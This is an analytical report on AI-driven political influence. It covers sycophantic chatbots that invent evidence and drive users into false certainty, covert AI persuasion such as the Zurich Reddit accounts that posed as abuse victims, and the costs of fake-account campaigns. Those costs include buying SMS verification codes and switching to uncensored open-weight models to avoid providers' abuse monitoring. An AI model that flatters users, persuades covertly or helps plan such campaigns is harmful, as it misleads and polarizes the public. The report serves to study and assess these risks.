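new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this if you are right ÷ chance of hearing it if you are wrong)

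Suppose someone is 60 percent sure that a new policy has raised crime, which means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An acquaintance agrees with them. If they think this acquaintance would agree 80 percent of the time when they are right and 50 percent of the time when they are wrong, the agreement is 1.6 times as likely if they are right. Multiplying their odds by 1.6 gives 2.4, or about 71 percent. Four more agreements of the same kind raise their confidence to 79, 86, 91 and finally 94 percent.

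If the acquaintance is an agent that agrees with everybody, it would have agreed whether the person was right or wrong. The ratio is then 1, not 1.6, and five agreements, or five hundred, should have left the person at 60 percent. The arithmetic was otherwise correct. Synthetic consensus provides no evidence either when one operator has told all five accounts to agree with everyone.

Knowing that the agent flatters people helps only if one knows how much. If it agrees automatically half the time and otherwise behaves like the honest acquaintance, it agrees 90 percent of the time when the person is right and 75 percent when they are wrong, a ratio of 1.2. After five agreements, someone who knew this would correctly end up 79 percent confident, while someone who didn't would still reach 94 percent.

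Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a fuller version of this process to study why some chatbot users come to hold bizarre beliefs. The simulated user is perfectly rational and starts undecided about a yes-or-no question of fact. In each round, the user expresses an opinion with a probability that matches their current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. When it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just expressed, inventing evidence if necessary.

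Because the user updates on the chatbot's answer, they are likelier to express the same opinion next, and the chatbot is likelier to give the same answer again. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99 percent sure of something false within 100 rounds. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only a tenth of the chatbot's answers were sycophantic, and half the time when all of them were. The other half of the users became equally sure of the truth, also because the chatbot agreed with them. A population that started out undecided therefore split into two confident camps, although the chatbot was designed only to agree.

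Two remedies reduced the problem but did not remove it. The first stopped the chatbot from inventing evidence, but it could still mislead some users by choosing which true facts to report. The second had users suspect that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimate how much from its behaviour. These users were rarely misled by constant flattery because it is easy to spot, but a chatbot that was sycophantic half the time still misled more of them than an impartial one did. The bias was even harder to detect when the chatbot also reported only true facts.

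The model shows what can happen, but how often it happens in the simulations depends on the assumptions. The simulated users have no friends, newspapers or rival chatbots to consult, and they never lose interest in the conversation. The question they discuss also has a true answer. Many political disputes involve factual beliefs of this kind, but Bayes' rule cannot settle disagreements about values, such as how to weigh liberty against safety.

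Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on people. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all the numbers were even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might then see 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. The person becomes more certain without learning which one is right. When the chatbot instead gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent of people found the rule. Only 5.9 percent did with an ordinary GPT-5.1. The results were similar with a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses, both in how few found the rule and in how much their confidence rose.

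So a chatbot can mislead people without being instructed to, at least in a number puzzle, and models that aren't deliberately sycophantic may also be a concern. The results probably differ from Conlon and Schwardmann's because this chatbot could help only through its choice of examples, and it chose uninformative ones.

Conlon and Schwardmann offer their own Bayesian account, in which users expect flattery and correct for it. As evidence, they note that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. However, in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants who discussed politics with validating chatbots thought the chatbots were unbiased, so they probably corrected for very little. Experience with commercial assistants also wouldn't help someone who mistakes an agreeable chatbot for a fellow voter.

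The two accounts can also coexist because an experiment that reports averages can show people converging even while a few individuals spiral into certainty. The spirals in the simulation took up to 100 rounds, so a three-minute chat would be unlikely to produce one.

### Hostility towards opponents

Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions, confidence or choices. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to a campaign that wants to stir up hostility. In it, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1, in up to four exchanges. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of either the participant's party or the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with the participant's position. Affective polarization, measured as the gap in warmth towards the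 two parties on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 47.5 before the conversation.

The chatbot that shared both the participant's party and opinion most resembles a sycophantic agent in a campaign. People who talked to it ended up with the highest affective polarization of the four groups. Polarization was 3.12 points lower among people whose chatbot shared only their party, 5.29 points lower among those whose chatbot shared only their opinion, and about 3 points lower among those whose chatbot shared neither. That last difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly understood the chatbot's stance.

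The comparison group again limits the conclusion. Everyone had a conversation, and Kim and colleagues used the one with an agreeing fellow partisan as the baseline, reasoning that most political talk is of this kind. The other three conversations may therefore have reduced hostility while the agreeable one changed nothing, so the differences cannot show that the agreeable conversation made anyone more hostile than before.

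The experiment shows that agreement is not divisive in itself. When the agreement came from a supposed opponent, participants felt 4.27 points warmer towards the other party than the baseline group did. An operator who wanted to drive people apart would have to choose the persona carefully, because an account posing as a friendly opponent could bring them closer together.

Participants' own opinions barely differed between the four groups, which seems to conflict with the finding that validating and challenging chatbots move people in opposite directions. Part of the reason may be that Kim and colleagues measured opinions by asking participants how much they agreed with a summary of their own view, which the participants had just checked and edited. Most presumably agreed strongly from the start, which left little room for them to become more extreme.

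The chatbots were also polite, because the researchers had told them to be, whereas the Internet Research Agency's accounts often abused the other side. None of these experiments set out to test whether agreement combined with contempt for the other side makes people more hostile, although a polarization campaign would most likely use that combination.

### Disguise and repetition

Most participants in these experiments knew they were talking to an AI. A campaign's targets would think they were talking to a person, which might make the agreement more powerful. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues partly tested this by telling some of the 801 participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. The label made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.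 But participants trusted the supposed human more and were more willing to go back to it for advice.

A disguise might therefore get an agent more conversations without making each one more effective. But the participants read only one reply, about an imagined quarrel. Unlike an anonymous adviser, a disguised agent can also claim to belong to the user's party, and the results on party identity suggest that this could matter.

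The conversations were also short, and there is little evidence that their effects last. Kim and colleagues questioned 1,627 participants again at least four weeks later, and by then the differences in affective polarization had disappeared. Only one of the main differences remained. People whose fellow partisan had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their own view on the issue. The small shifts in opinion that Rathje and colleagues found may fade in the same way.

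An agent that befriends people, however, would talk to them many times. The effect of repeated agreement could add up, as it does in the simulations, or people could get used to it and stop listening. The closest thing to evidence is a study, described by Penn State, of 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. Over long conversations, the details the chatbot stored about its users could make it more likely to agree with them and mirror their views. That finding is about the chatbot's behavior, and whether weeks of such agreement would change users' opinions is still an open question.

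## Persuasion experiments and field studies of covert accounts

In the experiments described so far, agreeable chatbots moved political opinions by two or three points. Chatbots that argue for a position move people further, and a polarization campaign could also use them to argue opposite positions to opposing camps. Researchers have also studied persuasion outside the laboratory, where a campaign has to find its own audience.

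### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants of a fixed position, whatever they already thought. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they completed seven, which took about nine minutes.

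In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved them 11.8 points. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent.

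The experiments included the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used earlier conversations to train a reward model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn, Llama generated several replies and the reward model selected one. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or slightly beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training Llama to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference.

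This result is weaker evidence than it first seems that an operator could run a propaganda system privately. The newer GPT-4o still did nearly 3 points better in a later experiment. The reward model was also a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so an operator could not have run this system out of OpenAI's sight. An open model could presumably replace it, but the training used more than 56,000 conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after, and few operators have comparable data.

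The amount of information in a conversation mattered more than psychological technique. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which suggests that designs like GoLaxy's, which depend on profiling people, may gain little from it.

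Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, though a propagandist would have little reason to care. Across all the experiments, 81 percent of the models' checkable claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to pack in facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The reward model also made the Llama models slightly less accurate. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts gets more of them wrong.

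However, the models pushed everyone who discussed a statement towards the same position, and people who had disagreed with it at the start moved further than average, by 15.2 points. Conversations like these would tend to bring a divided population closer together rather than polarize it. To drive people apart, an operator would have to push them further in the direction they already lean, where they have less room to move. The experiments also measured only agreement with policies, not dislike of opponents.

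A covert account faces a further limit because it has to pass for a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further. But it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters did after coaching. Even so, software could match coached elite debaters in thousands of conversations at once.

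### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in those experiments, had not agreed to take part in a study. They used r/changemyview, the Reddit forum whose threads Olejnik later used to test political personas. Users there award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider an opinion they have posted.

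The team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how semi-automated accounts replied to 1,061 posts without disclosing their use of AI. Some replies drew only on the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their posting history. A third group came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. The team used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B for the first two groups. A researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted.

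According to the draft, 18 percent of the personalised replies earned a delta, as did 17 percent of the generic ones and 9 percent of those from the specially trained model. The rate for human commenters was about 3 percent. Personalisation again made almost no difference.

These figures cover only 478 posts, because the team left out every post that somebody later deleted. This exclusion alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the success rate across all 1,061 posts would have been between 4 and 8 percent even if none of the excluded posts had produced a delta. Using deltas to measure persuasion is a bigger problem, because people on this forum have asked for counter-arguments and can award a delta for a single good point without giving up their position. Nobody measured their opinions before and after, or checked whether any change lasted.

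The accounts also had an advantage over honest commenters because they could invent personal histories to suit their arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found accounts posing as a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. The accounts claimed a personal identity or experience in 43 percent of these comments. About 93 percent contained disagreement, although 73 percent also conceded something to the poster.

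The accounts did roughly the opposite of what a sycophantic agent does, as the forum's rules require of anyone who replies directly to a post. They also held few real conversations, since their 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads. The experiment is good evidence that covert AI accounts can get strangers to respond and even to say they have reconsidered, but it provides no evidence that an agent can befriend someone over weeks.

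The draft also reports that no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments. Reddit's top lawyer said the company learned of the experiment only afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told their users in late April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the objections that the researchers had asked nobody's permission, broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and impersonated victims of abuse. The moderators were used to helping researchers who observed the forum, but they objected that this team had manipulated its members. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued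 that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding, according to 404 Media. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers then decided not to publish. Only the draft and an archive of comments survive. The archive does not show which model wrote each comment, so nobody can tell how well the open-weight model did.

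### Who saw the Russian tweets

The Internet Research Agency, which spent years befriending partisans on Twitter, had to build an audience, while r/changemyview already had one waiting for replies. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their timelines.

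In this study, 1 percent of users received 70 percent of the Russian content, and the top 10 percent received 98 percent. In the last month before the election, respondents' timelines contained an average of about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical respondent had no Russian posts in a given week. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents.

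Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in perceived polarization or in voting. But these are correlations, and people may not have read every post that appeared in their timelines. For nearly all the outcomes on issues and polarization, the study could rule out only relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations. It measured polarization by how far apart respondents placed Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on the issues, so it could have missed growing hatred of the other side.

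Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) measured partisan hostility in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*. They used survey data on 1,239 Republicans and Democrats from October and November 2017, and looked for changes among those who first interacted with a Russian account between the two surveys. The outcomes included warmth towards the other party and willingness to work with, socialise with or have a relative marry one of its members. None of the six outcomes changed substantially.

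Only 44 people in the main analysis had made such contact, because the analysis excluded anyone who had interacted with the accounts earlier. Including those people did not change the result. Users who interacted with the Russian accounts tended to be very interested in politics and to follow politicians and commentators from their own side. Bail and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have failed to sow discord because it mostly reached people who were already highly polarized.

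There is some evidence on the other side. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper which found that Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and their tone, after the Russian accounts actively contacted them. This is also a correlation, and a change in tone is not necessarily a change of opinion, but direct contact is closer to how a sycophantic agent would work.

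### Hostile posts in the feed

The Russian studies don't establish whether the posts were harmless or whether the wrong people saw only a few of them. An experiment on X can help separate these possibilities because the researchers controlled what people saw. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that showed several signs of hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For a week, the extension moved such posts down in some participants' feeds. In other participants' feeds, it added more of these posts, chosen to match their attitudes.

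At the end of the week, participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group with an unaltered feed. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

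The extension added about 11 hostile posts a day on average, not hugely more than the 4 a day that the average respondent in Eady's study received from Russian accounts in late 2016. But a few heavily exposed users account for most of Eady's average, whereas the extension delivered hostile posts to everyone in its group. All participants in the extension experiment already identified with a party, so being partisan did not protect them from becoming more hostile.

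This experiment is the best evidence in the section that a polarization campaign's material could have the effect its operator wants. It also supports the sceptics, because the posts already existed on X and the researchers only changed how they were distributed. An operator with fake accounts can write posts but doesn't control the feed. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it is unknown how long the hostility lasted.

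### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared laboratory and field effects in the same group of people. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, which ran on the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 and on Claude Sonnet 5, and had American voters use it for four weeks. They randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For one group, the assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally over the next eight weeks. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

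Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that the open conversation would have shifted a vote on the question by 21 percentage points. Their estimate for the covert campaign is 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The choice of model does not explain the weak result. In a separate experiment with a single conversation, DeepSeek, an open-weight model, moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. An open-weight model can therefore be very persuasive when people choose to discuss the subject with it.

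### Why the effect shrinks

Part of the gap is a matter of reach, which a simple formula makes clear:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

In the study by Velez and colleagues, the covert instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on each person reached. If limited reach alone explained the small overall effect, the effect on each person reached would have been close to 0.36. So limited reach cut the effect in half, and something else reduced it to about a fifth.

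Differences in attention probably explain much of the rest. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled 54 words, within a discussion of something else. The open chat contained 212 words and was only about basic income. The effect may also fade quickly. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on each person reached was 0.14, although these people may have differed from the others in other ways. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded.

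The third reason is that political messages tend to reach people who have already made up their minds, as the Russian posts did. To avoid this problem, Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues. Firm views are less of an obstacle to a polarization campaign than to one trying to win votes, because its operator may want to make committed partisans angrier. Their opinions may have little room to become more extreme, but the X experiment suggests that their feelings towards the other party can still get worse.

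### What a conversational agent could change

One-to-one conversation might ease the problems of reach and attention. The assistant built by Velez and colleagues had to wait for people to bring up a suitable subject. Abortion came up in only 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent. A fake account can find people who are already arguing about immigration and reply to them.

A covert account has less to lose than an assistant by being openly political. Participants who received the covert arguments were more likely to find the assistant biased and less inclined to keep using it. People expect an assistant to be neutral, but not a stranger in a political thread. The long chats in the British experiments suggest that a conversation, once started, can hold people's attention better than a post. In their later study, Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and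 covert operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations.

It is much less certain how many people would keep talking. The British participants had signed up for a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary attention a critical bottleneck. The Zurich accounts rarely commented more than once in a thread. The people most willing to discuss politics with a stranger are probably already strongly partisan, so conversation does little to solve the third problem.

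A campaign would also have to reach many people to shift average opinion. If each conversation moves a person 9 points and 40 percent of this remains a month later, as in the British experiments, the remaining shift is 3.6 points. To move a population's average opinion by one point, the agents would then have to talk with about 28 percent of it, or 14 million people in a country with 50 million adults. A campaign that reached 50,000 of them would move the national average by less than 0.004 points.

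A smaller target is more realistic. In a community of 5,000 activists, the same one-point shift would take about 1,400 conversations. The Zurich accounts posted more comments than that in four months. But a comment provides much less exposure than a nine-minute conversation, and activists' views may already be too extreme to shift much further.

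## What a campaign costs with and without open-weight models

Reaching 1,400 activists, let alone 14 million adults, takes money as well as patience. AI has made text very cheap, but an operator has other bills to pay:

total cost = set-up + accounts + text + review + distribution

Set-up costs cover building the software and inventing the personas. The cost of accounts is the price of a working account times the number needed, including replacements for banned ones. Text costs cover running the model, including for drafts that nobody uses. Review costs are the pay of the people who check the drafts. Distribution costs cover getting posts seen, such as through advertising or fees to influencers.

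To compare campaigns, one has to divide the total by what it bought:

cost per view = total cost ÷ views by real people

cost per person changed = total cost ÷ (people reached × share of them who change)

### Human writers against a model

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated the text and review costs. Its wage and workload figures came from job advertisements and news reports about Russian troll farms, which paid $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post written by a person costs 44 cents on average over those ranges, while a model could generate one for between 0.06 and 2.4 cents at 2023 prices.

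Since models make mistakes, Musser assumed that a person would check each draft. Using a model then saves money if

(wage ÷ drafts checked per hour + cost of generating a draft) ÷ share of drafts that are usable < wage ÷ posts written by hand per hour

If people check drafts six times as fast as they write posts, and generating a draft costs almost nothing, the model saves money once more than about one draft in six is usable. Musser did not know the true speed-up, so the analysis varied it from two to ten times, which put the average break-even point at one usable draft in four. If three drafts in four were usable, an operator would save about $3 million on ten million posts, or roughly two thirds of the cost of writing them by hand. The $3 million estimate is highly uncertain, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

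Musser also estimated how much it costs an operator when an AI company monitors for abuse. In the model, each draft carries a small chance of a ban, and each ban takes up half an hour to two hours of the operator's time, worth $6.84 on average. If the company catches fewer than one draft in a thousand, bans add little to the operator's costs. The company would have to catch about 4 percent of drafts to drive the operator back to human writers.

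An open-weight model gives the operator a better alternative than human writers. If the open model is 90 percent as reliable as the hosted one, the operator will switch to it once the company catches about 0.2 percent of drafts. Musser calculates that monitoring can then add at most $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, compared with up to $3.5 million if the only alternative is writing by hand. Elsewhere the paper gives $740,000 for an even smaller gap between the models, but this seems to be an error, because the paper's own formula gives about $100,000 with the average values.

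Open models have probably come closer to hosted models at writing short political posts since 2023. Olejnik's small open models, for example, stayed in character well without refusing. As the gap narrows, an operator loses less by switching to an open model to avoid a hosted provider's monitoring.

### The price of a fake account

Musser left out the cost of accounts, but noted that maintaining a large stock of them often costs more than writing the content. Accounts are cheap to buy. Most platforms text new users a code to check that they have a phone, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, introduced an index that tracks the vendors' prices for more than 500 platforms.

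In the year to July 2025, an SMS verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID. The average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. Codes for X and Instagram averaged $0.10 worldwide. Codes for messaging apps cost more, at $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

The high price of accounts in Japan and Australia gives people on Facebook only limited protection, because an operator can register an account in a country where accounts are cheap and use it to post about a country where they are expensive. This is harder on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the account's phone number. In the month before 61 national elections, account prices in those countries rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram. The University of Cambridge researchers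 suspect that influence operations were buying more accounts, though scammers and ordinary political marketers may also be busier before an election.

These prices are for codes, and not every code produces a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 percent with another. IntelEye, the Israeli company that ran accounts on DeepSeek, said only about a tenth of the accounts it bought worked.

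Platforms also remove fake accounts. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, three researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) bought likes, comments, shares and followers for posts they had made up, and traced the engagement to 30,011 fake accounts. Five weeks later, X had removed 82 percent of the accounts it hosted, Facebook 39 percent, Instagram 22 percent and TikTok 4 percent. Vendors use such accounts for bulk engagement, so a carefully designed persona might last longer. Removed accounts are also cheap to replace, since a ready-made account on X cost little more than one euro cent.

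### The bill for 130,000 posts

The pro-Trump network that Linvill and Warren found on X had 686 accounts and more than 130,000 posts, all replies to other users. Nobody outside the operation knows what it cost, but these prices allow a rough estimate. The table uses the American price for a code and OpenAI's 2023 price for a short GPT-4 post. The GPT-4 price should be well above the cost of running a small open model today. The estimate also assumes that somebody spent ten seconds checking each post and earned $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's range.

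| Term | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 686 at $0.26, no replacements | $178 |
| Text | 130,000 posts at $0.0024 | $312 |
| Review | 361 hours at $5.47 | $1,975 |
| Distribution | Free replies under other people's posts | $0 |
| Total, without set-up | | $2,465 |

Review makes up 80 percent of this cost. At $20 an hour, which may be more realistic for an American operation, review alone would cost about $7,200. Ten seconds per post is also optimistic, because reviewers would have to check posts 24 times as fast as Musser's average worker writes them. At Musser's slower speeds, review would cost about $11,500 even if every draft were usable.

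Changing the price of accounts makes less difference. Linvill and Warren found no sign that X had suspended any of the network's accounts. If X had removed 82 percent of them every five weeks, the operator would have needed roughly 4,000 accounts over the network's life, costing about $1,050.

Setting up the campaign could easily cost more than everything in the table combined. Someone wrote the software, and someone seems to have chosen many of the banner images to match the profile pictures. A programmer who charged $5,000 for a month's work would triple the total. The set-up cost doesn't grow with the number of posts, so it would matter less in a longer campaign.

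The operator may have skipped review, which would have saved perhaps $2,000. Anyone who spent ten seconds on each post would have noticed the prompt leaks that revealed which model the network used.

Writing the same posts by hand would have cost about $57,000 at Musser's average. AI saved a large percentage of that, but a political campaign or a state could easily afford the full amount. The saving matters more to a small group that could afford $2,500 but not $57,000.

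### What the money bought

A typical post in the network received several dozen views. At 30 views each, 130,000 posts would have had 3.9 million views, costing 63 cents per thousand. The network's 5,584 likes and reposts cost 44 cents each, even if all of them came from real people.

Ordinary advertising can be just as cheap. In another test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake advertising accounts to promote non-political posts. For €130 they got 200 likes and 206,234 views, or €0.63 per thousand views. Political advertising to Americans before an election costs far more, but the comparison suggests that reaching people through hundreds of fake accounts is not always cheaper than paying a platform.

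The cost of changing a person is much harder to estimate because nobody measured whether the replies changed anyone. If one view in 2,000 did, each person changed would have cost $1.26. If one in a million did, the whole network would have changed four people at over $600 each. Both rates are guesses, and the true effect could be zero.

The experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues provides a slightly firmer basis for estimating the cost of a polarization campaign. Seeing about 11 extra hostile posts a day for a week made people 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party. Those 77 views per person would cost about 5 cents at the Clemson network's price. The network's 3.9 million views would have been enough to do this to about 50,000 people.

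But the operator could not have arranged that, because a network of replies reaches whoever opens a thread and cannot show the same person hostile posts every day. One line from a stranger also probably has a weaker effect than a post already circulating among partisans. The 5 cents should therefore be read as a price under very favourable conditions.

### A forecast and some real budgets

In March 2024, Recorded Future predicted that language models would make content for influence operations 100 times cheaper, according to TNW's *LLMs have become a weapon of information warfare* (2024). For raw text this was already an underestimate, since a fall from 44 cents to 0.24 cents is a factor of more than 180. Once someone spends ten seconds checking each post, the factor drops to about 25. At Musser's slower checking speeds, even a very reliable model cuts the cost by only about 70 percent, a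 factor of a little over three. The forecast therefore holds for raw text, but writing was often a small part of a campaign's budget to begin with.

Musser cites a BuzzFeed News report that put the Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget at $10 million, with half set aside for cash payments, probably to its 600 employees, not all of whom were writers. A model that replaced every writer for free would therefore have saved less than half the budget.

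A more recent figure comes from one of the ChatGPT users that OpenAI linked to the Russian network Rybar. The user asked for help with commercial plans for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. That is more than 240 times the estimate for the Clemson network. The plans included a network of local agents, large public events, paid articles in French-language media, a website posing as investigative journalism, and a network of accounts to amplify it all. Most of these are forms of distribution, and a language model can't do much to make a public event cheaper.

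A proposal is a weak guide to real costs. It may include a large profit, and OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the plans. Still, the proposal indicates what professionals thought a client might pay for, and text was a minor part of that.

The Chinese police operation's reports described both local AI models and some 300 operators in a single province. Even at $1.41 an hour, the lowest wage in Musser's range, 300 people each working 2,000 hours would cost about $850,000 a year. Either the models could not replace these people or the organisation did not want them to. Musser speculates that a bureaucracy that rewards departments for their size may have little interest in saving labour.

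### Price per word or freedom from bans?

For a network like the one Clemson found, the price per word hardly matters. Generating its text with GPT-4 would have cost about $312 in 2023, so a free model could save at most that much. It may save nothing, because an operator who runs a model privately has to buy or rent the hardware.

Avoiding bans saves the operator more money. If an AI company had caught one draft in a thousand, the operator would have been banned about 130 times and lost roughly $900 worth of time, by Musser's figures. At one in a hundred, the loss would have been about $8,900, more than three times the rest of the bill. Musser also compared a hosted model, with one draft in a thousand caught, to an equally good open model that needs $600 of extra training. The open model became cheaper after about 130,000 posts, which is the size of the Clemson network. Its operator didn't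 need to pay for training because Dolphin was already free and uncensored.

But a ban can set an operator back by far more than an hour or two of work. The AI company may trace the text to the operator's social media accounts, which the platforms may then remove. For a spam network this is a modest loss, because new accounts cost cents. An operator who has spent a year winning followers or friends could lose relationships that can't be bought. Privacy therefore matters most to operations that build relationships slowly, including any that rely on sycophantic agents.

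Sycophantic agents might also have less need of an open-weight model, because much of what they write would look harmless and a company that checks drafts one at a time might catch very few. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o to write posts for fake accounts and published them automatically on every platform they tested. Their posts were not political, so this shows only that a hosted model will do the routine work. A company that looks at all of a customer's instructions together would be more likely to notice that the customer is running hundreds of invented voters.

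Running the model privately protects an operator from detection only if the staff are careful. OpenAI found the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi only because someone pasted a status report about it into ChatGPT.

### When accounts hold conversations

Using conversations changes a campaign's costs because it has to find people who will reply. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) worked out the cost of finding them in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first ran two survey experiments with about 10,400 participants, in which a chatbot persuaded people about as well as campaign videos did. Support for one immigration policy was still about 5 percentage points higher a month later. They then looked for people outside the experiments to talk to the chatbot.

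Researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements, and 55 people wrote at least one message to the chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents for running the model. If 5 conversations in 100 produce a lasting supporter, each supporter costs $74. Offering people a dollar to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money, reduced it to $48. The estimate for video advertising was $100 per supporter.

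That comparison favors the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would be as persuasive in real life as in the experiment, but that a video would keep only 1 percent of its effect. The 1 percent was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 experts. Using the median answer, 14 percent, would cut the cost of persuading someone by video from $100 to about $7. The researchers had reasons to be cautious, since real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But a chatbot's effect might shrink outside the laboratory too, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated it.

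The cost per conversation is more reliable than the cost per supporter because it doesn't depend on these assumptions. Chen and colleagues used Claude, a commercial model, and running it accounted for 5 cents of the $3.68 cost per conversation. A free open-weight model would therefore save at most 1.4 percent. The 14 million conversations needed to move a country of 50 million adults by one point would cost about $52 million, including $700,000 for the model. The 1,400 needed in a community of 5,000 activists would cost about $5,200.

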